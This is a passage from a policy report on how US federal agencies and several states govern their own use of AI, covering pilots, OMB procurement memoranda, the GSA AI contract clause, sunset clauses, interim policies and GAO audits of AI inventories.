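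The pilot seems to have influenced the state's conditions for using AI. Participants had been unsure what they could upload and how to check the results. The state now requires training before employees get access, bans entering personal or confidential information, and requires human involvement in work that AI produces. It also made an agreement on human review with a union representing 10,000 state workers. In recruitment, the state permits generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarizing, but not for making hiring decisions.

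These rules depend on employees noticing mistakes. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, asked in the Inquirer whether reviewers get enough training to catch "subtle or nonobvious errors". Researchers could have helped to answer this during the pilot by giving participants drafts with known mistakes and counting how many they found.

### California's sandboxes

California tested its tools in closed environments before using them for real work. In May 2024 the state signed agreements with five vendors for projects on traffic, road safety, tax inquiries, health facility inspections and access to public benefits for people with limited English. It paid each vendor $1 and allowed six months for testing, according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024).

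An agency first describes a problem and invites companies to propose solutions. The state's technology department then builds a separate sandbox, cut off from state networks, for each vendor the agency chooses. The agency uploads test data, and the vendor runs the expensive AI processing on its own systems. The vendor must load all prompts, responses and intermediate data into the sandbox so that the state can evaluate the work. The California Department of Technology's *California Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox Project* (2024) gives a cost limit of $500,000 per sandbox and an estimate of $5 million for ten tests.

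The sandboxes were supposed to contain only public, non-sensitive information. This protects privacy and makes findings easier to share, but it limits what the state can test. Job applications contain personal information, so a personnel office could test the hiring software in such a sandbox only with invented applications. That might expose a security fault or a crude bias, but it would not show how well the software handles the gaps and odd job titles in real résumés, or how much recruiters rely on its scores.

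In April 2025, the state announced contracts for the traffic, road safety and tax projects. The tax department had spent ten months testing a tool, built on Anthropic's Claude, that searches more than 16,000 pages of reference material for call center staff. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies* (2025) credits the tool with shortening the average inquiry but doesn't give the time saved or the share of wrong answers. It also doesn't mention the two health and human services projects. The state may have dropped them because they tested badly, which would be evidence that the sandboxes worked, or they may have taken longer.

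Both transportation tools went into production later that year. One answers engineers' questions about traffic, and the other drafts reports on places that are dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists. Before production, both completed a state risk assessment that included reviews of bias and privacy, according to the California Department of Technology's *From Hours to Minutes* (2026), an award nomination. The nomination reports that the traffic tool is 95% accurate at detecting delays at monitoring stations, but it includes neither an error rate for the safety reports nor the findings of the risk assessments.

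The nomination's main figure for the safety tool is also misleading. Nearly 60 engineers produced 560 draft reports in the first two weeks. Each report used to take 20 to 30 hours, so the department estimates that the tool avoided at least 11,200 hours of work. That is more than 180 hours per engineer, but two weeks normally has about 80 working hours, so most of these reports would not have been written without the tool. The extra reports may be a benefit if they help engineers fix dangerous roads sooner, but the department should not count them all as time saved.

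### Whether pilots lead to standards or just to deployment

Supporters argue that pilots can supply the evidence that standards bodies need. The California technology department hopes its testing will help the state create standards for buying and using generative AI. Its sandboxes suit this purpose because they keep the prompts and responses, so a second team could grade the same outputs and check whether it gets the same error rate. Even Pennsylvania's anecdotes are useful for deciding what to test. For example, a standard for legal research tools should include a count of invented cases. But setting a pass mark would also require knowing how often tools invent them, which Pennsylvania didn't measure.

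Critics worry that pilots become permanent whatever their results. An agency has already trained people and changed its routines by the time the results arrive, and the officials who started the pilot often judge it. Sharma told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she did not know of any politician who would enjoy announcing that a pilot had failed and the government was rolling it back.

These programs give the critics some support. All three governments continued or expanded at least part of what they tried, mostly because the tools were popular and saved time. But the tools did not become permanent without any review. Pennsylvania published an account of its pilot's failures and tightened its rules, and California assessed the risks of its transportation tools before deploying them. The reviews focused more on whether the tools were useful than on how often they were wrong. This may be acceptable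 for drafting emails, which an employee can check quickly, but it would not be enough for a tool that helps decide who gets a job.

A Chief AI Officer could make a federal pilot more informative without waiting for OMB to change M-25-21. Before certifying a trial of the hiring software, the officer could limit the trial to five vacancies and 90 days, and have recruiters choose the best hundred applications for each vacancy before they see the scores. The office would end the trial if more than ten of the recruiters' choices were missing from the software's top hundred. The trial wouldn't save recruiters any time, but no applicant would lose a job because of an untested score.

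## Contract terms for purchased AI

A trial like that needs the vendor's cooperation, and so do most of the minimum practices. When the personnel office buys its hiring software, the vendor keeps the model, the training data and the results of its own tests. The office can test the software from outside, but it can't make the vendor explain an odd score or announce an update unless the contract requires it. In 2024, DHS needed extra time for five tools because it lacked information from their vendors. An agency has the most leverage before it signs, while it can still choose a different product.

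Two OMB memoranda tell agencies what to put in their contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can order from, has also written a standard clause for language models.

| Terms | Issued | AI they cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | April 3, 2025 | Most AI that agencies buy | In force |
| M-26-04 | December 11, 2025 | Large language models | In force until December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |
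| GSA clause | September 28, 2026 | Language models that handle government data | Mandatory in new GSA contracts since October 19; formal rulemaking still to come |

### OMB's general rules for buying AI

The general rules are in M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). They apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to older contracts once the agency uses an option to extend them. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, and so are common commercial products with AI built in, such as word processors.

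This start date can leave an agency with a duty to test its software but no contractual right to do so. Suppose the personnel office signed a three-year contract for its hiring software in August 2025, with no option to extend. If the software is high-impact, M-25-21 has required the office to test and monitor it since April 2026. But M-25-22 does not require contract terms that provide for testing until the office buys again in 2028. The office could ask for an amendment before then, but the vendor could refuse or charge for it.

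For contracts covered by M-25-22, agencies should judge early, as far as practicable, whether a product is likely to have high-impact uses. If so, they must tell vendors what documentation they will need, for instance to complete the impact assessment. This works better for hiring software than for a general chatbot, because an agency that buys a chatbot for drafting letters may not foresee that recruiters will use it to compare résumés. A footnote in M-25-22 also misstates the test for high-impact AI as being "the primary basis" for a decision, when M-25-21 uses "a principal basis". The footnote defers to M-25-21, but a procurement official who reads only M-25-22 could set the bar too high and leave out terms the agency needs.

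The testing terms are the strongest part of the memorandum. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, such as every quarter, and vendors must provide the necessary access and time. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose the test data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. The personnel office could submit the same 2,000 old applications every quarter. If the software missed 12 of the 100 applicants the specialists rated best in January and 25 in April, the office would know that something had changed. If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives the applications during the test, but the office can still keep the specialists' choices private.

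Under M-25-22, an agency may let the vendor do the testing, but it must watch closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. The contract must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's methods and results internally. The memo does not give the public comparable access.

M-25-22 is weaker on updates. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before use, and that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies only have to consider asking for advance notice of new AI features. An agency whose contract doesn't require notice could learn about a new model from a change in its own test results, or not at all.

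Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data, or on the AI's outputs, without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. Contracts must also protect against vendor lock-in, where switching to another company costs too much. These protections can include help transferring knowledge, data and models in a form another vendor can use, rights to code written under the contract, and clear pricing.

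M-25-22 replaced OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) after about six months. Under both memoranda, procurement staff are supposed to work with experts from other fields. The most important difference for the public is in the risk rules they rely on. M-24-18 required agencies to align their purchasing with M-24-10, whose practices included testing for differences between demographic groups. M-25-22 refers to the shorter list in M-25-21, so each agency must decide for itself whether to ask vendors to support those tests. M-25-22 also made it policy to buy American AI where the law allows.

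### The memorandum on "unbiased" language models

In July 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". OMB implemented it through memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The order sets two principles for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favor of a dogma, and its developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

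Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Every new solicitation for an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

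Large AI developers already publish most of this material, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. It is also of little help to the personnel office, because a model card normally reports performance on general benchmarks, not on sorting applications.

An agency can ask for more information if it thinks its planned use requires it. This can include bias test results, the developer's instructions to the model, the types of output that filters block, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should generally avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Many agencies buy through resellers, and M-26-04 acknowledges that a reseller can supply only what the developer is willing to share.

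Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 in *Lawfare* for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. M-26-04 does rely on vendors' documents and test results, but when M-25-22 covers the same purchase, the agency also has a right to run its own tests. Under M-26-04, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. A long contract without options could therefore fall outside both memoranda.

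### Three versions of the GSA clause

OMB's memoranda bind agencies, so a vendor has to follow their terms only if its contract includes them. GSA's clause puts some of those terms into standard contract language.

GSA published the first draft of its AI contract clause on March 6, 2026 and gave companies two weeks to comment. The draft covered AI that contractors used to do their work as well as AI they sold to the government, according to JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026). It also included a license for the government to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose", which GSA later narrowed (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The original license could have removed a safeguard, because vendors sometimes have policies against lawful uses they consider dangerous.

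Companies objected to the cost and reach of the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of government suppliers, warned that excessive burdens would drive companies out of the federal market and leave the government less secure. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and issued a revised draft in June, which drew more than 75 comments. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license and the clearer protection of companies' intellectual property, but called the obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may have no dealings with the company that sells a product built on it, and no reason to sign that company's paperwork. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to drop the restrictions on foreign open-source components. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw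 the rule.

Civil society groups were more concerned about politics. In a joint letter, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC, Upturn and the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the "unbiased AI principles" as a main concern. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

GSA issued the final text of its AI contract clause on September 28. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describe the main changes.

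| Subject | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data | Only AI that the government is buying, including office software in which an LLM is a material feature |
| Political content | Compliance with the "unbiased AI principles"; no built-in partisan or ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity; documents on the principles if the government asks |
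| Suspension | Until the vendor has fixed performance problems | At any time |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Obligations depend on a company's role, such as developer or integrator | Obligations apply if a subcontractor handles government data |
| Open-source AI | No separate treatment of fully open models | Main contractors need not pass on the foreign-control rules for fully open models and open-source components |

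The revision met many of the industry's objections but gave the government a broader right to suspend a model. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the clause a significant improvement, partly because it leaves officials less room to use it as a political weapon. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase whose meaning Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know. Vendors can't know either, and the broader right of suspension gives them a reason to avoid answers that the current administration might dislike.

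The clause is a class deviation, which lets GSA depart from its usual acquisition rules before it finishes a formal rulemaking. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment. GSA has not announced dates for that process. It planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it.

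### Which terms protect the public

For a job applicant, the most valuable terms are those that let the agency find and act on mistakes, and M-25-22's testing rights are the best example. The GSA clause adds a requirement that the vendor notify the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety limits or makes the model less accurate. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the clause's combination of notice, access to the replacement model and tests that the buyer runs. Notice alone leaves the vendor to judge whether a change is harmful. A new model could do better on average and still rank older applicants lower, and a vendor that never sees the agency's hiring results might not notice.

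Protections against lock-in mainly save money, but they also make the duty to stop using a system more realistic. An office that cannot move its records out of a vendor's system will be reluctant to shut it down. The ban on training with agency data keeps applicants' résumés out of commercial models and protects government information. GSA went further to protect government information by restricting data about how the government uses a model, because someone could infer an agency's private plans from the questions it asks. That restriction does little for applicants. The preference for American AI serves industrial policy and security.

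The truth-seeking principle could help the public, for example by discouraging agencies from buying a chatbot that gives benefit claimants false answers. The neutrality tests are less relevant to most high-impact decisions. M-26-04 gives the example of comparing a model's answers to pairs of political prompts, which would not show whether hiring software treats older applicants fairly. If the software uses an older kind of machine learning instead of an LLM, the GSA clause does not apply to it, and the agency can decide whether M-26-04 does. The same is true of most face recognition, so for many of the riskiest tools the vendor's obligations depend on how well the agency follows M-25-22.

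### Enforcement

The written terms give agencies strong remedies. M-26-04 directs agencies to make its requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the GSA clause, a vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours, and the government can suspend the model without proving a fault. If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

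It isn't clear whether any agency has used these terms against a vendor. The GSA clause has been mandatory for less than seven weeks, and agencies usually settle problems with vendors in private correspondence, so a successful demand for test results might never become public.

In the best-known federal action against an AI vendor, the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the order followed a disagreement between the company and the Defense Department over the department's demand to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The order shows that the government will give up a major product when it objects to a vendor's terms, but not whether an agency would do the same because software ranked applicants badly. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the inventory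 no longer gives the contract numbers needed to look up a vendor's terms.

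## Expiry dates, pauses and temporary bans

M-26-04, the memorandum on "unbiased" language models, expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. Lawmakers and officials often put an expiry clause like this, also called a sunset clause, in a provisional rule because they expect to know more by the time it ends.

The word "sunset" can also mean the date by which an agency must switch off a tool that does not comply with the rules. This has nearly the opposite effect of a rule expiring. The personnel office would have to turn off the scores if it missed a deadline for testing its hiring software, but it could keep using the software untested if the testing rule expired.

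### Federal expiry dates

Congress and OMB have set end dates for several parts of the federal AI rules, but not for the minimum practices.

| Rule or body | Where the date comes from | Ends | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Center of Excellence at GSA | AI in Government Act, section 103 | December 27, 2025 | Congress |
| Contract terms for language models | M-26-04 | December 11, 2027 | OMB |
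| OMB's legal duty to require inventories | Advancing American AI Act, section 7225 | February 21, 2028 | Congress |
| Chief AI Officer Council | M-25-21 | April 3, 2030 | OMB |
| Compliance plans every two years | M-25-21 | 2036 | OMB or Congress |
| Minimum practices, duty to stop, yearly inventory | M-25-21 | No end date | – |

The federal requirement for AI inventories appears to expire on February 21, 2028. The U.S. Code's *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* directs OMB to require inventories within 60 days of December 23, 2022, "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The 60 days ended on February 21, 2023, and "thereafter" more naturally refers to that date than to the day the law took effect. Counting from the day the law took effect would give an expiry date of December 23, 2027.

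The two-month gap between those dates could determine whether the law still requires OMB to make agencies publish their 2027 inventories. If agencies followed the 2025 calendar, they would submit their entries by December 22, one day before the earlier date, and publish them in late January. If the earlier date applies, the requirement would have ended by then.

Agencies would still have to keep inventories after the law lapses. M-25-21 requires a yearly inventory and a public version, with no end date, and Executive Order 13960 from 2020 also requires inventories. However, no statute would require them any longer. In M-25-21, Vought cited section 7225 as the source of the requirement, and a later director who wanted to drop the inventory could point out that the section had expired.

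The Chief AI Officer Council is less important to the public. It brings together the Chief AI Officers of the large agencies and several White House and intelligence officials to share templates and coordinate their use of AI. If OMB let it end in 2030, agencies would still have to follow the minimum practices, but each would have to work out more of the details alone.

The requirement to write compliance plans lasts longer. The first plans were due in September 2025, so on a two-year cycle that runs until 2036, the last would be due in September 2035. OMB can change this schedule by updating M-25-21, because agencies must also write a new plan within 180 days of any update.

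The oldest expiry clause has already taken effect. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required GSA to run a center of AI expertise for other agencies, in a section that would expire five years after enactment. The U.S. Code gives the enactment date as December 27, 2020, so by its original terms the section expired on December 27, 2025. This ended GSA's duty to have the center but did not forbid it from keeping one. OMB's duty to issue guidance comes from the next section, which the expiry clause does not cover, so M-25-21 did not lose its legal basis.

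Congress may add more expiry dates. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in April. The bill would give a legal basis to NIST's AI standards center, which is supposed to help develop lasting standards, but would end the center after six years. The bill's subtitle on agency AI officers and a Chief AI Officers Council closes with a section headed "Sunset". None of that subtitle's headings mentions inventories.

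### Replacement without notice

The largest changes to the federal rules so far came from a new administration rather than from expiry clauses. It ended Executive Order 14110 after about 15 months and M-24-10 after about a year.

*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order that led to M-25-21, described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation. President Trump signed it on January 23, 2025, less than eight weeks after agencies first had to comply with M-24-10's minimum practices. Officials could object to the cost of the practices or to the policy behind them, but they had little evidence yet of how the practices worked.

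An agency can prepare for an expiry date. If the personnel office knew that a rule on demographic testing would end in December 2027 unless OMB renewed it, the office could sign a testing contract ending that month, and applicants' groups could collect evidence for keeping the rule. When OMB replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, an office that had just paid for demographic tests learned that it no longer had to run them.

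Sudden replacement also has advantages. OMB can correct a bad rule at once instead of waiting years for it to expire, and it can avoid a gap by issuing the new rule in the same document that ends the old one. Vought did this with M-25-21, but Trump did not do it with the national security framework. Even under M-25-21, agencies had a year to document the new practices, so there was a gap in enforcement although a rule was always in effect.

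### The theory of temporary laws

A law with an expiry date ends unless lawmakers renew it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until they repeal it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that this difference matters because legislation is so hard to pass.

Gersen compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Call the political cost of passing a permanent law P, the cost of passing a temporary one T, and the cost of renewing it R. Lawmakers usually care less about costs in the future, so a cost one year away counts for only δ times as much as the same cost today, where δ is less than one. If the law comes up for renewal after k years, and defending it in the meantime costs nothing, the temporary law is cheaper when:

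T + δᵏR < P

For example, suppose that P is 10, T and R are both 6, and δ is 0.9. With a five-year term, the discounted cost of renewal is about 3.5, so the temporary law costs about 9.5 in total, slightly less than the permanent one. With a three-year term, it costs about 10.4, slightly more than the permanent one. In practice, defending a law also has a cost, which tends to be lower for a short-term law because its opponents can wait for it to end. Gersen concludes that neither kind always costs less.

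A memorandum is much easier to renew than a law because it needs no vote. The end date of the Chief AI Officer Council therefore matters less than the inventory law's. If OMB lets the council lapse by oversight, the director can revive it with another memorandum, but reviving the inventory duty would take an act of Congress.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that lawmakers facing a new risk have to decide early, when they know little, and an expiry date makes them decide again once they have seen the rule in operation. The delay also gives early panic or enthusiasm time to fade. Alexander Hamilton used similar reasoning to defend the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, arguing that Congress would have to debate the army regularly and vote in public, which would give opponents a chance to raise the alarm.

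However, Gersen acknowledges that lawmakers could examine a temporary law less closely when they renew it. Congress argued intensely over the USA PATRIOT Act before renewing most of its expiring provisions in 2006. But the general sunset laws that about half the states adopted from 1976, which made agencies periodically justify their existence, had disappointing results. The reviews took a lot of work, and Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi as saying that the states abolished only trivial regulations.

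Kysar (2011) finds that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. There is little evidence on either side. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, who studied temporary laws empirically, notes a shortage of research on how legislatures use them in practice.

Sofia Ranchordás, who studies law and innovation, adds two tools in *The Innovation State* (2015). One is the experimental regulation, which officials try out and evaluate before applying it widely. The other is the sunrise clause, under which a rule takes effect only once certain conditions are met. Ranchordás also argues that regulators should sometimes wait for more information before making even a temporary rule.

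A sunrise clause would suit the federal AI rules well. OMB could require now that agencies use a NIST test for hiring software as soon as NIST publishes one, and the formal standard would then replace the provisional rule without further negotiation. OMB has instead set fixed end dates. M-26-04 will come up for renewal in December 2027, whether or not there is an agreed way to test language models for bias.

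Temporary rules can also make planning harder. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás responds that some short-term uncertainty may be necessary to keep the law in step with society, which gives people more certainty in the long run. This defense depends on someone updating the rule. If the end date moves every year but the rule stays the same, a vendor faces the short-term uncertainty without a law that keeps up with society.

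### Maine's ban on generative AI

States and cities faced the same choice in 2023, when employees began using ChatGPT before their governments had any rules for it. Maine banned generative AI from executive branch business on June 21. *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023), issued by MaineIT, the state's technology office, applied to every device on the state network. Agencies could ask for a waiver, and they could keep using chatbots that MaineIT had already approved. MaineIT wanted time to assess the risks fully and write a policy.

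The ban was to last "at least" six months, after which the office would review it. This set a minimum length but no end date, so the ban would have stayed in place without a review, whereas a rule with an expiry clause would have lapsed.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that much would change in six months. In StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*, he noted that NIST and others had already published AI frameworks, and suggested that employees could use the tools productively if they kept citizens' private information out of them.

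Before the six-month pause ended, State Senator Nicole Grohoski proposed an emergency bill to restrict agencies' use of advanced AI, but legislative leaders blocked it by six votes to four, according to The Maine Wire (2023). Senator Mattie Daughtry, who spoke for the bill, warned that problems would be harder to correct once agencies had built them into their systems. The vote left the decision with the technology office, so the pause did not lead to the public debate among lawmakers that Hamilton expected from temporary measures.

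The state extended the ban by three months. The ban's replacement, the Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy*, came out on July 19, 2024, almost four months after the extension was due to end. The policy allows only the tools and uses on an approved list. A person must check AI output before anyone acts on it, and employees may not enter confidential information or use the output "to arrive at a final decision". The policy also limits how much of a document AI may write. For example, AI can help with the first draft of a press release if the agency discloses it, but it cannot write half of the text.

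Maine carried out a review and replaced a blanket ban with more precise rules, as Gersen's theory predicts. But the state seems to have needed the time mostly to write its policy, rather than to wait for new information. The policy cites NIST's framework from January 2023 and a White House document on AI rights from October 2022 as sources for its principles, and both were available before the ban began. The rule on confidential information also resembles Pugh's suggestion.

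The ban may have had a more lasting effect on what agencies treat as normal. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2013), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, present temporary law as a kind of nudge toward better choices. A short ban can keep agencies from becoming dependent on a tool before there are rules for it, whereas pilots often create that dependence. Maine's permanent policy still prohibits any generative AI that the state has not approved. But software that the state approved earlier stays approved if the vendor adds generative AI to it, unless officials withdraw the approval.

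The new policy has no end date and no date for its own review, although agencies must review approved tools every year. Its limits on AI-written text could therefore stay in place long after the technology has changed.

### Seattle's interim policy

Seattle let employees use generative AI under provisional conditions instead of banning it. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in City of Seattle* (Loter, 2023) advised staff not to invest heavily in the technology or rely on it for critical work while the city studied the risks. Loter, the city's technology chief, issued the policy on April 18, 2023 and set it to expire on October 31 unless the city reauthorized it. The city's procedures allowed extensions of six months at a time.

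A team of advisers delivered the City of Seattle's *Generative AI Policy Recommendations Report* (2023) on August 31, two months before the interim policy expired. Loter approved a permanent policy on October 23, and it took effect on November 1, the day after the interim one ended. The City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* kept much of the earlier text but changed several rules.

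| Subject | Interim policy | Permanent policy |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Purchase request and approval by the department | Pre-approved tools, or a request that the technology office reviews |
| AI added to existing software | No permission needed | No new approval needed, but the technology office can restrict it |
| Human review | Employees should check content for bias | A person must review all output before official use, and departments must document how |
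| Confidential data | Prohibited | Prohibited unless suitable protections are in place |
| Training on city data | Not covered | Prohibited for models outside the city's control |
| Bias | General advice | A racial equity assessment before use |
| End date | October 31, 2023 | None, but a review every year |

Seattle is the best example of an expiry date working as the theory predicts. The city consulted advisers and employees during the interim period, then tightened some rules and relaxed another. It could have extended the interim policy but did not. The date may not fully explain this, because Loter had planned the research when he issued the policy and was also responsible for writing its replacement. A city with the same date but nobody assigned to the work might have extended the policy.

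Seattle has since revised its rules again, though no expiry date required it to. The city drew on nearly 40 AI pilots for the revision, according to Government Technology's *Seattle's New AI Plan Builds on Past Work, Updates Policy*. A yearly review can apparently prompt revision much as an expiry date does, if the officials in charge want new evidence and can collect it.

### Renewal and lapse

Interim policies are not always replaced by permanent ones. In May 2024, Maryland's technology department expected to fold its interim guidance on generative AI into a fuller policy later that year (Maryland DoIT, 2024). Oregon was still updating its interim guidance in September 2025. *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025) set requirements for Microsoft Copilot and for AI inside other software. Oregon revised its guidance rather than renewing it automatically, but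 labeling a policy "interim" puts little pressure on officials to replace it if they can keep the label indefinitely.

Renewal can take even less effort. Lieu and Obernolte's *American Leadership in AI Act* would extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts by changing "5 years" to "7 years" in an existing law. The extension may well be justified, since NIST needs people who can write AI standards, but the amendment does not require anyone to review what the first five years achieved. Chief AI Officers can renew waivers just as easily through the yearly certification.

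An expiry date in a memorandum can't guarantee that the rule will last that long. OMB replaced M-24-10 eight months before the extensions it had granted were due to end. Gersen found that lawmakers seldom repeal short-term laws early, because opponents can save their effort until the law expires. That finding fits OMB less well, because OMB did not have to win a vote and so had little reason to wait.

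The inventory law is a better test of whether Congress uses an expiry date to review a rule. By early 2028, lawmakers will have several years of inventories to examine. They could ask why so many deployed high-impact uses lacked the required risk information. They could also write the most useful inventory questions into the law so that OMB could not drop them, or decide that the inventory is not worth the paperwork.

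However, the lapse could easily go unnoticed because agencies will still have to file inventories under M-25-21. When a tax cut or a surveillance power expires, the people who depend on it complain. But an applicant who looks up the hiring software in March 2028 will probably find the same kind of entry as before, even if OMB is no longer required to publish the list.

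## What audits of the inventories found

An applicant who looks up the hiring software has to trust the agency's description of it. An auditor can check whether the agency published a list, whether it filled in the required fields, whether the entries are true, and whether the safeguards work. Checking the safeguards for the hiring software would mean testing how many good applicants it misses.

Between December 2022 and May 2026, academics, GAO and an inspector general published at least six reviews of federal AI inventories or the governance around them. Only one examined a particular tool's safeguards in detail, and its auditors relied on documents and interviews without running the tool.

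### The first check, in 2022

The earliest review came from outside the government. In Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined how far the government had carried out the AI in Government Act and two executive orders from President Trump's first term, including Executive Order 13960, which created the inventories. They looked for public evidence that agencies had met each requirement, and searched more than 200 agencies for inventories and regulatory plans.

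Auditors could verify fewer than 40% of the requirements. Roughly half or more of the agencies had not filed an inventory, and 88% of those examined had not produced a plan identifying their powers to regulate AI.

This method shows what the public could find, but it can't distinguish an agency that did nothing from one that did the work privately. GAO later found that the National Science Foundation and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had prepared inventories but published no entries. The foundation considered all its uses internal, and USAID had identified none that it should make public.

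### GAO's review of 20 inventories

GAO could see more because it had the lists that agencies sent to OMB. Its December 2023 review covered the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported a total of 1,241 uses, about 200 of which were in operation. The other three said they had no AI. Agencies had cleared 888 of the uses for publication. Some of the other 353 may not have been sensitive, because GAO counted a use as undisclosed if the agency left blank the question of whether it could be published.

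GAO compared each inventory with the official template, ran electronic checks for errors and questioned officials about what it found. Five agencies had given complete information for every use: the Education and Justice departments, the National Science Foundation, OPM and the Social Security Administration. The other 15 agencies' inventories had gaps or errors.

| Problem | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
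| Required information missing | 13 | 346 uses had no stage of development |
| Stage not among the template's options | 9 | 151 uses |
| Research that the agency should have left out | 9 | 277 uses |
| Entries that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 at the State Department alone |
| Duplicate names | 4 | Eight entries also had matching summaries |

Some of these errors were harmless, such as when the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development. Others distorted the totals, since the 277 research uses made up 22% of the government-wide count.

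GAO could identify blank fields itself, but it relied mostly on officials to learn which completed fields were wrong. It also started from the agencies' own lists, so it was unlikely to find uses that agencies had left out.

Executive Order 13960 contained an early version of the duty to stop. It required agencies to review their AI against the order's principles, which include accuracy and reliability, and to plan to fix or retire any use that fell short. GAO found that ten agencies had such a plan, two had an incomplete one and eight had none. The Commerce and Interior departments considered a plan unnecessary because they had decided that their uses already met the principles. Education and OPM had complete inventories but no plan, so a complete inventory did not mean that an agency was managing the systems in it. GAO did not assess whether the AI met the principles.

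### Homeland Security's entries

In February 2024, GAO reported on a closer review of DHS. The department's bureaus had submitted 79 uses for the 2022 inventory, and its central technology office cut the list to 21, removing sensitive uses and pure research, among others. Two of the 21 were cybersecurity tools at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and GAO set out to examine both.

One tool in the inventory scored how much confidence to place in incoming reports of cyber threats. Ten months into the audit, CISA staff told GAO that the tool was not AI. The central office had listed it because it met the broad definition in Executive Order 13960. GAO concluded that the inventory was inaccurate, although the two offices seem to have disagreed more about the definition of AI than about what the tool did.

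The process behind the entry was a bigger problem, because the central office relied on the bureaus to decide what was AI and had no step for checking their answers. When it asked for corrections, some bureaus did not reply. CISA's staff did not understand how to have an entry removed, and the disputed tool was still on the public list in November 2023. DHS had no way of knowing how many of the other 19 entries were wrong, and a sample of two, with one doubtful entry, is too small to estimate the number.

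The second tool, Automated PII Detection, looks for personally identifiable information in threat reports. An analyst checks what it flags and removes personal details unrelated to the threat. GAO assessed the tool against 11 practices from its AI Accountability Framework, a 2021 guide for managers and auditors. CISA had carried out four fully and five partly. It had not documented where the data used to develop the tool came from or assessed whether that data was reliable. This matters because a tool developed on a narrow range of names may miss others.

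The auditors read technical specifications, workflows and test plans, and interviewed the officials in charge. They could judge whether CISA had a sensible process, but to measure how well the tool worked, they would have had to run it on sample reports and count the names it missed.

The audit led CISA to collect some of this evidence. According to GAO, by January 2025 CISA was tracking the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time it took to share a report, and was testing the tool on samples with varied name and number formats. GAO's public notes do not give the false detection rate or the other results.

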